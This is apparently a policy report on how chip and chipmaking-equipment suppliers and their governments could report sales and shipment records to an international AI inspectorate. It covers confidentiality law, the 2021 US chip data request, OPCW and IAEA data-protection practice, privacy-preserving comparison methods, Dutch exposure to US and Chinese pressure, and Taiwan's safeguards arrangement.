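The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has a similar exception. It protects information that is secret, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but it does not override EU or national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities in the public interest. The Netherlands could therefore require ASML to report to a Dutch authority, though it would probably need a treaty or a further law to send the reports abroad. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use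 exports lets national licensing authorities share information with one another while protecting commercially sensitive details. That exchange is limited to EU governments and the European Commission, so it does not include an outside inspectorate.

American export-licensing data is confidential too, but Congress can get it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) quotes the Export Control Reform Act, under which the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand any information obtained under the export rules. BIS has been slow to comply. By January 2023, it had answered a November 2020 request with one small batch of documents. A foreign firm that reports its customers to BIS still has to assume that members of Congress may read the report.

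Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act allows up to ten years in prison for disclosing a trade secret without authority for use abroad. A 2022 amendment to the National Security Act raised this to between five and twelve years where the secret concerns a "national core key technology" and the offender acts for a foreign power. The government's list of these technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below. In August 2025, prosecutors used the National Security Act against three people accused of stealing TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets, and in December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, which had employed one of the three. These laws punish unauthorised disclosure, so TSMC could still report customer data with its customers' consent or under a new statute. Production recipes, and perhaps yields, would be more dangerous to disclose than a list of buyers.

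Chinese law is the hardest for outsiders to satisfy. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval, and serious breaches can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan. An international inspectorate might not count as a foreign law-enforcement body, but a company with staff in Shanghai would not want to risk a ruling that it does. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids helping to carry out a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies and lets those companies sue for damages. In March 2025, the State Council added rules that let ministries summon an offending firm and order it to change its conduct. If China had joined an AI agreement, Beijing could approve the reports. If it hadn't, a supplier with service logs on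 Chinese servers might have to break one country's law to comply with another's.

### The 2021 data request

The United States has already asked the chip industry for much of what an inspectorate would need. In September 2021, during a chip shortage that had idled car factories, the Commerce Department's BIS published *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. It had 13 questions for firms that make, supply or distribute chips and 13 for firms that buy them. It asked producers to list the products with the largest backlogs, where each was made and packaged, and each product's top three customers with their shares of its sales. Other questions covered stock, delivery times and spare capacity. Firms had 45 days to answer.

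BIS promised to protect business secrets. A firm could mark pages as confidential if it explained why and cited a legal ground, but it also had to supply a version for the public file. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel answers from firms that refused.

The offer of confidentiality did not satisfy the firms. SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) quotes TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, telling reporters that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data". Three of TSMC's five largest customers were American, so it was also protecting American firms' secrets from their own government. Taiwan's economics ministry said chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent.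 An opposition leader asked whether TSMC could stay competitive if it complied, and a private investor asked a court to stop the company from naming its customers to foreign governments. Hsu and Wang's *TSMC would not reveal confidential customer information to the US* reports that Kung Ming-hsin, a Taiwanese minister who also sat on TSMC's board, told legislators that confidentiality agreements bound the company.

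South Korea's trade ministry objected to how much information Washington was asking for. An SK Securities analyst quoted by Lincoln Daily News saw a geopolitical risk in giving Washington information about Chinese customers.

People in the industry in China feared that the data would help the United States choose targets for sanctions, according to Shen's *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others*. SCMP's *US-China tech war* reports that Xinhua, the state news agency, called the request part of a plot to use chips to restrain China. The Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office promised to monitor what TSMC handed over, according to Global Times' *TSMC must not compromise to US government's order* (2021). But full answers might have revealed less than the critics feared. One consultant quoted in SCMP's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's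 compliance* doubted that any Chinese state-owned body was among TSMC's top three customers.

Washington gave way before the deadline. According to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021), it reportedly let firms group their figures under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of by client. Raimondo telephoned the heads of the big chipmakers and got a promise from each to comply. What they then filed was thin:

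- TSMC submitted a public questionnaire and two restricted documents. The questionnaire gave the shares of its chip types in production and revenue but left out customer names, stock and bottlenecks, as Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) found. TSMC said that no part of its response contained customer-specific information.
- Samsung marked everything confidential and still left out its customers. In Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*, it cites "contractual obligations". It also withheld stock volumes, Asia Business Daily reported.
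- SK Hynix gave its stock by industry instead of by product and kept part of its answer confidential.
- ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, left most of the form's columns blank and attached a data sheet that the public could not open.
- Hyundai and Kia, which buy chips, reportedly decided not to answer after consulting the South Korean government.

The US Department of Commerce was satisfied with the responses to its request. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) describes more than 150 high-quality responses, including some from nearly every major chipmaker. They showed that the median buyer's stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five, and that the shortage was worst in a few older types of chip. The department said it was pursuing firms that had given little or no information, but it does not appear to have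 used the Defense Production Act.

The request served its stated purpose because finding a shortage doesn't require customers' names. An inspectorate looking for diverted chips does need those names, and the firms withheld them even from a friendly government that was openly threatening to compel disclosure. BIS got further with its January 2025 foundry rule, because chip designers must consent to disclosure to gain "authorised" status. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring a similar consent clause in every contract for AI chips.

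### How existing inspectorates protect company data

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has the more detailed published rules. OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three classes (Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected) by how much damage a leak would do and how much advantage it would give somebody. Its examples of Highly Protected information include a detailed list of customers with the quantity sold to each. The government that supplies the information chooses the class, but it may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

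In most inspections, the plant can keep its most sensitive papers on site, where inspectors read them. Otherwise, OPCW staff see only what their duties require, and the organisation logs each access. Files on a particular plant carry a code instead of its name where possible. Governments get 30 days' notice before a new employee can see confidential data about them. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* adds secrecy agreements that last for five years after an employee leaves. It also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose customer list got out could not expect compensation from the organisation.

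Under these rules, a document's class determines how carefully staff must handle it, but not which governments receive it. Other member states routinely receive annual declarations, even Highly Protected ones. That would matter a great deal for chips, as would the OPCW's warning that combining information can produce something more sensitive than any of the sources. An AI inspectorate that merged ASML's, TSMC's and Nvidia's records would create a map of the industry that no company or government has now, and that map would be a prime target for hackers.

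Strict handling can also be slow. OPCW (2008) told governments not to send confidential papers by email, ordinary post or courier. A representative had to deliver them by hand, by appointment, in front of two staff members in a particular room in The Hague. That may suit an annual declaration, but it would be unworkable for weekly reports on thousands of chip shipments.

The IAEA's duty is similar, but its published wording is more general. Under the safeguards text in IAEA (2026), staff may disclose industrial secrets only to the agency's head and to colleagues the head has authorised because their work requires it. The protocol the agency signed with Britain (UK Government, 2018) repeats the duty to take "every precaution" with commercial, technological and industrial secrets. In the United States, a company can also ask its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to protect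 information bound for the agency. The company must identify the sensitive passages and give reasons, and the NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate. Chip firms would probably insist on a similar step, though each request would take time.

### A leak from the OPCW

The OPCW's confidentiality rules have failed at least once. In May 2019, an internal assessment of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on the website of a group critical of the organisation. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blamed two former inspectors, "A" and "B", for mishandling confidential information, though it found too little evidence to conclude that either had sent the document to the website.

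Inspectors A and B had both signed secrecy agreements. Inspector A wanted an engineering study of two gas cylinders. Although his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders, he recruited university professors, emailed them from a personal Gmail account and gave them a USB drive. He said the drive held only public material, but a forensic examination found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B kept discussing confidential details with staff after he had left the organisation. Both men refused to take part in the investigation, so the report gives only the organisation's side of a bitter dispute over its findings.

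The leak didn't concern a company's customers, and it doesn't show that such leaks are common. But the inspectors apparently acted out of conviction, and the prospect of punishment didn't stop them. An inspector who believed that his superiors were ignoring a forbidden training run might leak Nvidia's sales ledger. The OPCW responded with more training, annual declarations by staff and a review of its rules. A chip company would be safer if the inspectorate never held the whole ledger, because then nobody there could copy it.

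### Four ways to share less

Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that proves a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology that would ease this tradeoff for AI models and code is unfinished. Sales ledgers are easier to protect because they are only lists, and mathematicians have long had ways to compare lists without exposing them.

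**Aggregate totals.** Suppose an inspectorate wants to know how many memory stacks SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron delivered in a month, but none of them will reveal its own figure. SK Hynix picks a secret random number, say 500,000, adds its 40,000 stacks and passes 540,000 to Samsung. Samsung adds 25,000 and passes on 565,000. Micron adds 35,000 and returns 600,000 to SK Hynix, which subtracts its secret number and reports 100,000. (A real system would choose the random number so that the running total gave no clue to its size.)

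This protects each firm's figure as long as the other two don't share their information with each other. With only two firms, it would protect neither, since each could subtract its own figure from the total. It also can't detect whether a firm has added the wrong number, and even a correct total may hide a case like Sophgo's.

A supplier can keep its customer ledger confidential and still let inspectors check later that it hasn't been changed. Each week, the supplier runs the ledger through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and sends only that string to the inspectorate. Changing one digit in the ledger would produce a different string. If a dispute arises a year later, the supplier shows inspectors the ledger, and they check that it still gives the same string. Each entry also needs a long random number, or an inspector could guess its contents by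 hashing every plausible customer and quantity until one matched.

A supplier can prove that one sale is in its ledger without revealing the rest. It can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. With a million sales, this takes about 20 rounds. The supplier then reveals only the sale in question and about 20 hashes, and the other 999,999 sales stay secret.

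Sealing prevents anyone from rewriting the records after an accusation. It could also have helped in Iraq, where UNSCOM suspected officials of adjusting their declaration to match what suppliers had already disclosed. If the government and the suppliers both seal their figures before either side opens them, neither can copy the other. But sealing does not reveal that a record was already false or that a sale was never recorded. Lenovo would have sealed Hao Global's false paperwork in good faith, and the seal would have shown only that nobody had altered it afterwards.

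**Private comparison of serial numbers.** An inspectorate may want to know which of the chips Nvidia sold into a country are missing from that government's register, without giving either side the other's list. Simply hashing the serial numbers would not work. If they had ten digits, there would be only 10 billion possibilities, and a single graphics card could try them all in seconds. Both sides can add secret keys instead:

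1. Nvidia turns each serial number into another number, raises it to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. The government does the same to its own list with a different secret power.
2. They exchange the scrambled lists, and each applies its own secret power to the other's.
3. The inspectorate compares the two doubly scrambled lists. The order of the powers makes no difference, so a chip on both lists has the same value on each.

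Suppose a serial number is converted to 4, Nvidia's secret power is 3, and the government's is 5. Each party raises the number it receives to its secret power, divides by the prime 23, and keeps the remainder. Nvidia's step turns 4 into 18, and the government's turns 18 into 3. If the government goes first, 4 becomes 12 and then 3, so the result is the same in either order. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work backwards to the serial number.

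If Nvidia sold 50,000 chips and 42,000 match the government's list, the inspectorate can ask Nvidia for the records of only the other 8,000. However, the government could list the serial numbers of chips it had already sent elsewhere, and these would still match. The stickers in the Supermicro case would also have passed this test, so inspectors would still need to physically check some of the chips. Nvidia could also leave chips off its list. Both sides should therefore seal their lists before comparing them, so that inspectors can later check a sample against other records.

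The comparison also has to run on computers that all sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for confidential computations, which all the parties would verify. Comparing serial numbers would need very little of its capacity.

The fourth method relies on trust in a neutral audit firm, which reads the supplier's books and tells the inspectorate only what it needs to know, such as that the declared shipments are correct to within 1%. The customer list stays with the supplier, but the auditors have seen it and could leak it.

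An accountant, unlike a formula, can compare an invoice with the bank payment and the shipping papers. If 5% of invoices are false, and this comparison exposes the false ones, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in a thousand is false, the chance is about 6%, so a small fraud would probably go undetected. Even checking every invoice can miss a buyer who paid and took delivery but lied about what would happen to the goods afterwards. It also matters who chooses the accountant. Megaspeed hired its own law firm to count its chips, and governments will reasonably give that less weight than a count by someone the inspectorate had chosen and paid.

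These methods would also make it easier for firms to accept the draft agreement's rule that the inspectorate must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. With sealed ledgers and private comparisons, it would receive mostly meaningless strings of characters, plus the records of missing chips.

### Compulsory or voluntary reporting?

The chemical weapons treaty relies on national laws that compel companies to report. Britain must make detailed annual declarations about certain chemical plants, and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives its energy department the powers to do so (DESNZ, *OPCW inspection guidance*). Offences under Australia's equivalent act include making false or misleading statements and interfering with monitoring equipment (Australian Government, 1994).

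Making disclosure mandatory solves several of the problems that made the customer questions fail in 2021. Firms' contracts usually allow them to disclose what the law requires. Firms that cooperate also don't lose business to firms that keep customer data private, because a customer that dislikes disclosure can't avoid it by switching from Samsung to SK Hynix. And when every firm must report, a missing report is a reason to investigate, whereas in a voluntary system the firms with the most to hide can decline and nobody can distinguish them from firms that are just cautious.

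Voluntary reporting could start before any treaty exists. It also suits information that is hard to define in a statute, such as a salesperson's sense that a customer is odd. A firm that faces penalties for wrong statements may send its suspicions to its lawyers instead of to inspectors. The IAEA's voluntary scheme, which collects enquiries that companies refused, depends on people being willing to mention things they are not sure about. Firms would probably volunteer more if they had legal protection for honest mistakes.

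An AI agreement could apply these approaches to different kinds of information. Every supplier would have to report a short, fixed list of facts about each AI chip, such as its model, serial number, date of sale and first buyer, with penalties for lying. Suppliers could voluntarily report suspicious enquiries through a separate channel. They would keep data on yields, prices and unreleased designs under seal until inspectors needed it to resolve a specific discrepancy.

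## What do the Netherlands and other allied governments risk by supplying information?

Companies in existing inspection systems usually report to their own government, which then reports to the inspectorate. ASML's records would probably likewise reach an AI inspectorate through the Dutch government. That government would then have to answer for them to both the United States and China, either of which could seriously damage the Dutch economy.

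### What the Dutch government has on file

ASML needs a Dutch licence to export its most capable machines. The application should identify the machine, its value, the buyer and the destination factory, and the buyer signs an end-user statement saying what the machine is for. Dutch customs also receives an export declaration when the machine leaves the country. An inspectorate would want both records, because a company can hold a licence for a machine it never shipped.

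The Dutch licence files for the machines that matter most in China go back only a few years. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the Netherlands issued its own licence requirement for previously uncontrolled chipmaking equipment in June 2023, using an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets a member state act alone for reasons of public security. The rule applied to the newer immersion DUV machines from September 2023, and to the NXT:1980i only a year later. On the Centre for Technology & Statecraft's figures, up to 91 of China's 270 NXT:1980i machines arrived before 2024, so there should be no Dutch licence files for them. Customs may still have the export declarations, but the standard customs code covers almost every kind of chipmaking machine, and none of these records show whether a machine is running.

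Dutch officials would need a legal basis to send any of this information to an inspectorate. The EU's customs code lets member states share confidential data with authorities outside the EU for customs cooperation under an international agreement, and the EU has had such an agreement with the United States since 1997. An inspectorate is not a customs authority, so an AI agreement would probably have to name it as a recipient. The EU would have to consent, since it makes customs law for all its members. Licence files would need a separate provision, since the dual-use regulation does not cover sharing them outside the EU.

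If the Netherlands reported a national total for immersion machines exported to China, it would disclose ASML's sales figure. It already reports its chemical trade to the OPCW, but those totals can hide what each firm sold because many firms trade in chemicals. ASML's sales to China are also sensitive within the Netherlands. In October 2025, Dutch television questioned the company about export data on its sales to Chinese firms with ties to the defence industry.

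### Japan, South Korea and Germany

Japan's records would fill some of the gaps in ASML's by covering Nikon's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's equipment. In 2023 Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 foreign-trade law, CSIS reports. China put pressure on Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Over the next two months, China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan and opened an anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese chipmaking chemical.

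South Korea could report on high-bandwidth memory, but its memory makers are exposed to Chinese retaliation in a way that ASML is not. Samsung has a huge factory in Xi'an and SK Hynix has one in Wuxi, where Chinese officials could obstruct their operations. In 2017 China punished the Korean retailer Lotte for South Korea's decision to host an American missile-defence system. Lotte had provided the land, and Chinese authorities closed most of its supermarkets in China, officially over fire safety.

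Germany has less to report than its industry would suggest. Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML, but most goods move within the EU without an export licence or customs declaration, so German government records would mainly cover what the two firms send directly outside the EU.

CSIS concludes that allies' controls are weaker than American ones because of limited willingness and enforcement capacity as well as missing legal powers. The same factors probably hinder the sharing of records. A parliament that did not fear the consequences could pass the necessary law within a year or two.

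### Pressure from Washington

The United States has leverage over ASML because ASML's machines contain American technology. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. According to CSIS, a December 2024 version of the rule covers foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip of US origin, which is defined so broadly that practically every chip qualifies. Washington has so far been lenient with the Netherlands and Japan. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, it has adopted stricter controls first and given them time to follow, but Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

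The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline. The sponsors' summary, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* (Senate Democrats), describes a countrywide ban on selling or servicing "chokepoint" equipment, which China cannot make for itself, such as immersion DUV machines. The bill would also cut off foreign exports and technical support to every facility run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC, five of China's main chip companies.

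The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a March 2026 draft, would give allies 150 days to match American rules before the United States applied them itself. Agencies would have to publish regulations again every year, so allies might never finish aligning. If ASML kept servicing machines in defiance of the American rules, the United States could in theory cut it off from American technology, fine it and even seize its assets, according to ChinaTalk.

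If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027. Allies would have to use their national powers, because changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, the main international list of controlled dual-use goods, require the consent of every member, including Russia. CSIS says adding an item can take up to three years.

Versions of the bill differ on servicing. The Senate text published by the U.S. Congress asks allies to require licences for servicing at the listed facilities and then to deny them, which comes to nearly the same thing as a ban. Faisal reports that negotiators later softened this, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines. To get it, ASML would presumably have to tell BIS which factory it wanted to visit, which machine was faulty and what its engineers meant to do. BIS would then acquire a partial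 copy of ASML's Chinese service log without involving The Hague or any inspectorate. (An outright ban would leave ASML with much less to log.)

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that congressional leaders plan to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and want a final vote before the holiday recess. The article also quotes a senior European official as saying that the White House describes the MATCH Act as purely an initiative of Congress.

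### The Dutch response

Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby Commerce Secretary Lutnick and members of Congress, a trip he called "exceptional" (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). He told reporters that both countries wanted to keep sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but that "cooperation by force" was undesirable (Euronext, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*).

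By November Sjoerdsma was blunter. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that he told parliament on the 26th that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) cites a Reuters report that, if this failed, he planned to ask Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the EU. Whether Washington could agree would depend on how much discretion the final text left to the Commerce Department.

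Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Dutch MPs then wrote to American lawmakers that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten also announced a direct appeal, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

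Yet the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, the month of Sjoerdsma's lobbying trip. The United States launched this group in December 2025 to coordinate friendly countries' supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. Joining the group while opposing the bill is consistent if one takes Šefčovič's distinction seriously. The Dutch government will work with the United States on terms it has accepted, and objects to terms imposed on it. It could therefore accept a duty to report to an inspectorate if it had helped negotiate that duty. But membership of an American-led group will make it harder for the Dutch to present themselves as neutral.

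The Dutch also have reason to worry about what Washington would do with better information. Six months after the House committee on China published its findings on toolmakers' sales there, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, though the findings may not have caused the bill. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would directly give Washington a list of every ASML machine in China, with the address of each factory. That list would be very useful to anyone drafting another such bill.

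### Pressure from Beijing

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. At a 20% share, China would have accounted for about €2.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in third-quarter sales. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the MATCH Act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, or roughly half of its Chinese business if China's share stays at 20%.

China is unlikely to retaliate by refusing ASML's machines, because its chipmakers still need them, but it has other targets. When the Netherlands was moving closer to American export controls, China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, warned of consequences and said China "won't just swallow this", according to CSIS. China has since expanded its legal tools, and its 2024 export-control regulation provides for a list of restricted foreign companies much like the American one.

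Restricting mineral exports is the obvious way for China to retaliate. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, and ASML's machines use rare-earth magnets to move wafers very precisely. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed licences for seven of these elements. In October 2025 Beijing announced case-by-case review for rare earths used in making advanced chips and the equipment that produces them, though it suspended those rules for a year under a truce with Washington. Chinese officials might be able to hurt a Dutch company just by delaying a licence decision.

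The Nexperia dispute shows how quickly a conflict over one company can spread. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It packaged about 70% of them in Dongguan, China. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to gain the power to block decisions by Nexperia's management. Four days later, China banned exports from the company's Chinese operations. Within a month, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico for lack of chips, and European carmakers were warning of shutdowns. China began granting exemptions after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

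Karremans said the intervention arose from specific acts by Nexperia's chief executive (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025, *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris*). But Beijing had reason to suspect American involvement, because Dutch court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US export restrictions.

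Taking control of a Chinese-owned company is far more hostile than filing an export report, so the Netherlands shouldn't expect the same reaction to every discrepancy it reports. But the harm could easily spread to other countries again. China's ban hurt carmakers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, which gave their governments a reason to want the Dutch government to back down.

### Would a treaty duty protect the country that reports?

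A small state might be safer reporting to an international body than to the United States. If an agreement that China has also signed requires every supplier state to file the same form, the Netherlands is only meeting its obligations by reporting. Retaliation would also achieve less, because punishing a government makes sense mainly if it could have acted differently, and the Dutch government would have no choice about whether to report.

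The Netherlands risks Chinese retaliation because China could easily trace the information to it. Dozens of countries export chemicals, but ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and has only one serious foreign rival, Nikon, in immersion machines. If the inspectorate asked Beijing about 12 immersion machines missing from a Chinese declaration, Chinese officials would probably know that the information came from the Netherlands. They might then retaliate, for instance to make the Dutch government slower to answer follow-up questions or readier to accept a weak explanation.

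Australia's experience in 2020 gives some support to both views. In April its government called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In May China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, and it later took measures against wine, coal and other goods. Also in May, the World Health Assembly called for an evaluation of the international response to the pandemic, in a resolution that more than 120 countries co-sponsored and China accepted. China did not mount a comparable campaign against the other co-sponsors. The comparison is imperfect, because China had opened its barley investigation in 2018 and the resolution was milder than Australia's demand. But it suggests that a government takes a much bigger risk by speaking up alone than by taking part in a common procedure.

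Making inspectors' questions routine therefore probably protects a reporting state more than the inspectorate's international status does. Frequent innocent errors would help, although they are a nuisance for inspectors. About 70% of large chemical transfers produce a discrepancy, so an OPCW letter about one hardly implies that the exporter has accused anyone. If chip reports were equally messy, a question about 12 machines would be one of hundreds. With accurate records and agreed definitions, the same discrepancy would be much better evidence, but a question about it would also be much more embarrassing for Beijing.

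A reporting duty could also protect the Netherlands from Washington. In June 2026, ASML's inventory of EUV machines contradicted Lutnick's suspicion that one was in China. The Dutch government would find it easier to send an inspectorate such an inventory if it had already been sending one every quarter for years.

All of this depends on China being a member. If China stayed out, the Netherlands would be reporting on it to a body run by its rivals, and Beijing would have little reason to treat that differently from reporting to Washington. Taiwan might be unable to claim the protection, since most international bodies do not admit it.

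### Terms that would make reporting safer

Negotiators could do a good deal to make a Dutch report look like paperwork instead of an accusation:

- Every supplier state should report the same facts on the same dates. The United States would report on Nvidia and Applied Materials, and China on Huawei and its own toolmakers.
- Importing states should report too, and both sides should seal their figures before either sees the other's. The inspectorate would find any mismatch itself and write to both governments, since the Dutch figure might be the wrong one.
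- Government reports should contain no suspicions, so that no minister had to put his name to them. Those belong in the companies' separate voluntary reports.
- Members should use the data only for verification. This would be hard to enforce, because American officials who had read a list of SMIC's machines could not forget it when they next revised their export controls. It would be safer to show other governments only the discrepancies that remained unexplained.
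- Trade measures against a state because of its reports should count as a violation, and other members should have to help that state.
- A member that wanted to stop reporting should have to give a year's notice. Chinese or American pressure would then have to last much longer than the Nexperia dispute's 50 days before it could stop the reports.

The promise of help would be worth little if the help came slowly. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, lets the EU respond to economic pressure on a member with tariffs and other measures. But the European Commission can take four months to examine a case, and the member governments can take another eight to ten weeks to decide whether it counts as coercion. By comparison, Honda ran out of Nexperia's chips in four weeks. In the first months of a dispute, a shared stockpile of magnets and simple chips would probably help the Netherlands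 more than a legal remedy.

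## How could Taiwan report to an international body that does not admit it?

The Dutch government could negotiate the terms on which it reported, but Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might be excluded from the talks. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and only about a dozen states now recognise the one in Taipei. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and objects when an international body treats it as a state, for instance by letting it sign a treaty.

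Taiwan can sometimes attend meetings of international bodies when Beijing allows it, but that permission can lapse. It was an observer at the World Health Assembly from 2009 to 2016, under the name Chinese Taipei. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. An AI inspectorate would need a more durable arrangement, because it would have to keep counting the world's AI chips regardless of who wins Taiwan's elections.

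### How the IAEA inspects Taiwan

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for decades, although Taiwan is not a member. American inspectors did the work first, under a 1955 nuclear cooperation agreement, and the IAEA took over under a three-way agreement in 1964. A new version replaced that agreement on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote. The new text is reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/158.

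The agreement rests on a list of nuclear goods:

1. When American nuclear goods reach Taiwan, the two governments jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks of arrival. They give the quantity, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the names of the sender and recipient.
2. The IAEA adds the goods to an inventory and sends both governments a copy every year. Plutonium that Taiwan produces with listed goods goes on the inventory too.
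3. Inspectors check that nobody uses anything on the inventory for a military purpose.
4. The United States suspends its own right to inspect the listed goods. If the IAEA can no longer vouch for an item, the item comes off the inventory and the American right revives. Washington can then ask for what the IAEA knows about it.

Two weeks is much faster than the chemical weapons treaty's annual declarations. But a joint notification gives the IAEA one agreed figure, so the agency cannot compare the exporter's account with the importer's, as UN inspectors could in Iraq.

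Three days after the signing, the IAEA's board recognised Beijing as the only government entitled to represent China, and the agency has since treated its relations with Taipei as non-governmental. A footnote in a 2025 IAEA document on safeguards reads "And Taiwan, China", and another states that the names used imply no opinion about any territory's legal status. Taipei dislikes the label but lets the inspectors in. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission describes routine and unannounced inspections as well as "transparency visits".

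It is less clear who would answer for a violation. Under the agreement, the IAEA's board would call on "the Government concerned" to correct the violation and could then report the matter to the UN. But neither the IAEA nor the UN recognises that government. Beijing cannot answer for a violation either, because it controls none of Taiwan's nuclear sites. In practice, Taipei supplies the information and the United States backs it.

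The arrangement continued after the United States stopped recognising Taipei in 1979. The 1971 text also covers any later nuclear cooperation agreement that replaces the one from 1955. The current cooperation agreement is in the names of two nominally private offices, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). In it, AIT and TECRO make commitments for themselves and for "the authorities they represent", which avoids calling those authorities a government.

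Beijing had little chance to stop any of this, since it joined the IAEA only in 1984. It also had reason to leave the inspectors alone, because it did not want Taiwan to have a nuclear bomb. An AI agreement would give China a say from the start. But Beijing would again have something to gain, since TSMC's records show how many AI chips American companies are buying.

### The weapons programme behind the inspections

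Taiwan worked on nuclear weapons for about two decades while inspectors were visiting. The main facility was a Canadian research reactor that the IAEA had been inspecting under a separate agreement since 1969. The reactor produced plutonium, but Taiwan would have needed a reprocessing plant to extract it from the used fuel.

In 1976 the United States protested about Taiwan's interest in reprocessing nuclear fuel, and Taiwan promised to give it up. Inspections in early 1977 raised new concerns. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", according to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. Later that year the two governments secretly agreed to limit Taiwan's nuclear work.

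Taiwan did not keep to the limits. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a general ordered Taiwan's nuclear institute in 1985 to become able to produce weapons within three to six months, and Taiwan began building a secret reprocessing plant. A Taiwanese scientist, Dr Chang, told the Americans about the work and moved to the United States in 1988. That year Washington made Taiwan close the reactor and abandon the plant, which was filled with concrete.

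The institute credits the IAEA with detecting suspicious activity at several important points, but blames the agency's difficulties partly on a weak safeguards agreement. One weakness is that INFCIRC/158 covers only listed goods and whatever Taiwan makes with them, not all nuclear activity on the island. Taiwan bought much of its sensitive equipment in Europe, and a plant built with European equipment would not have to be on the list until listed material or equipment went into it. An AI agreement that covered only Nvidia's orders at TSMC would have a similar gap.

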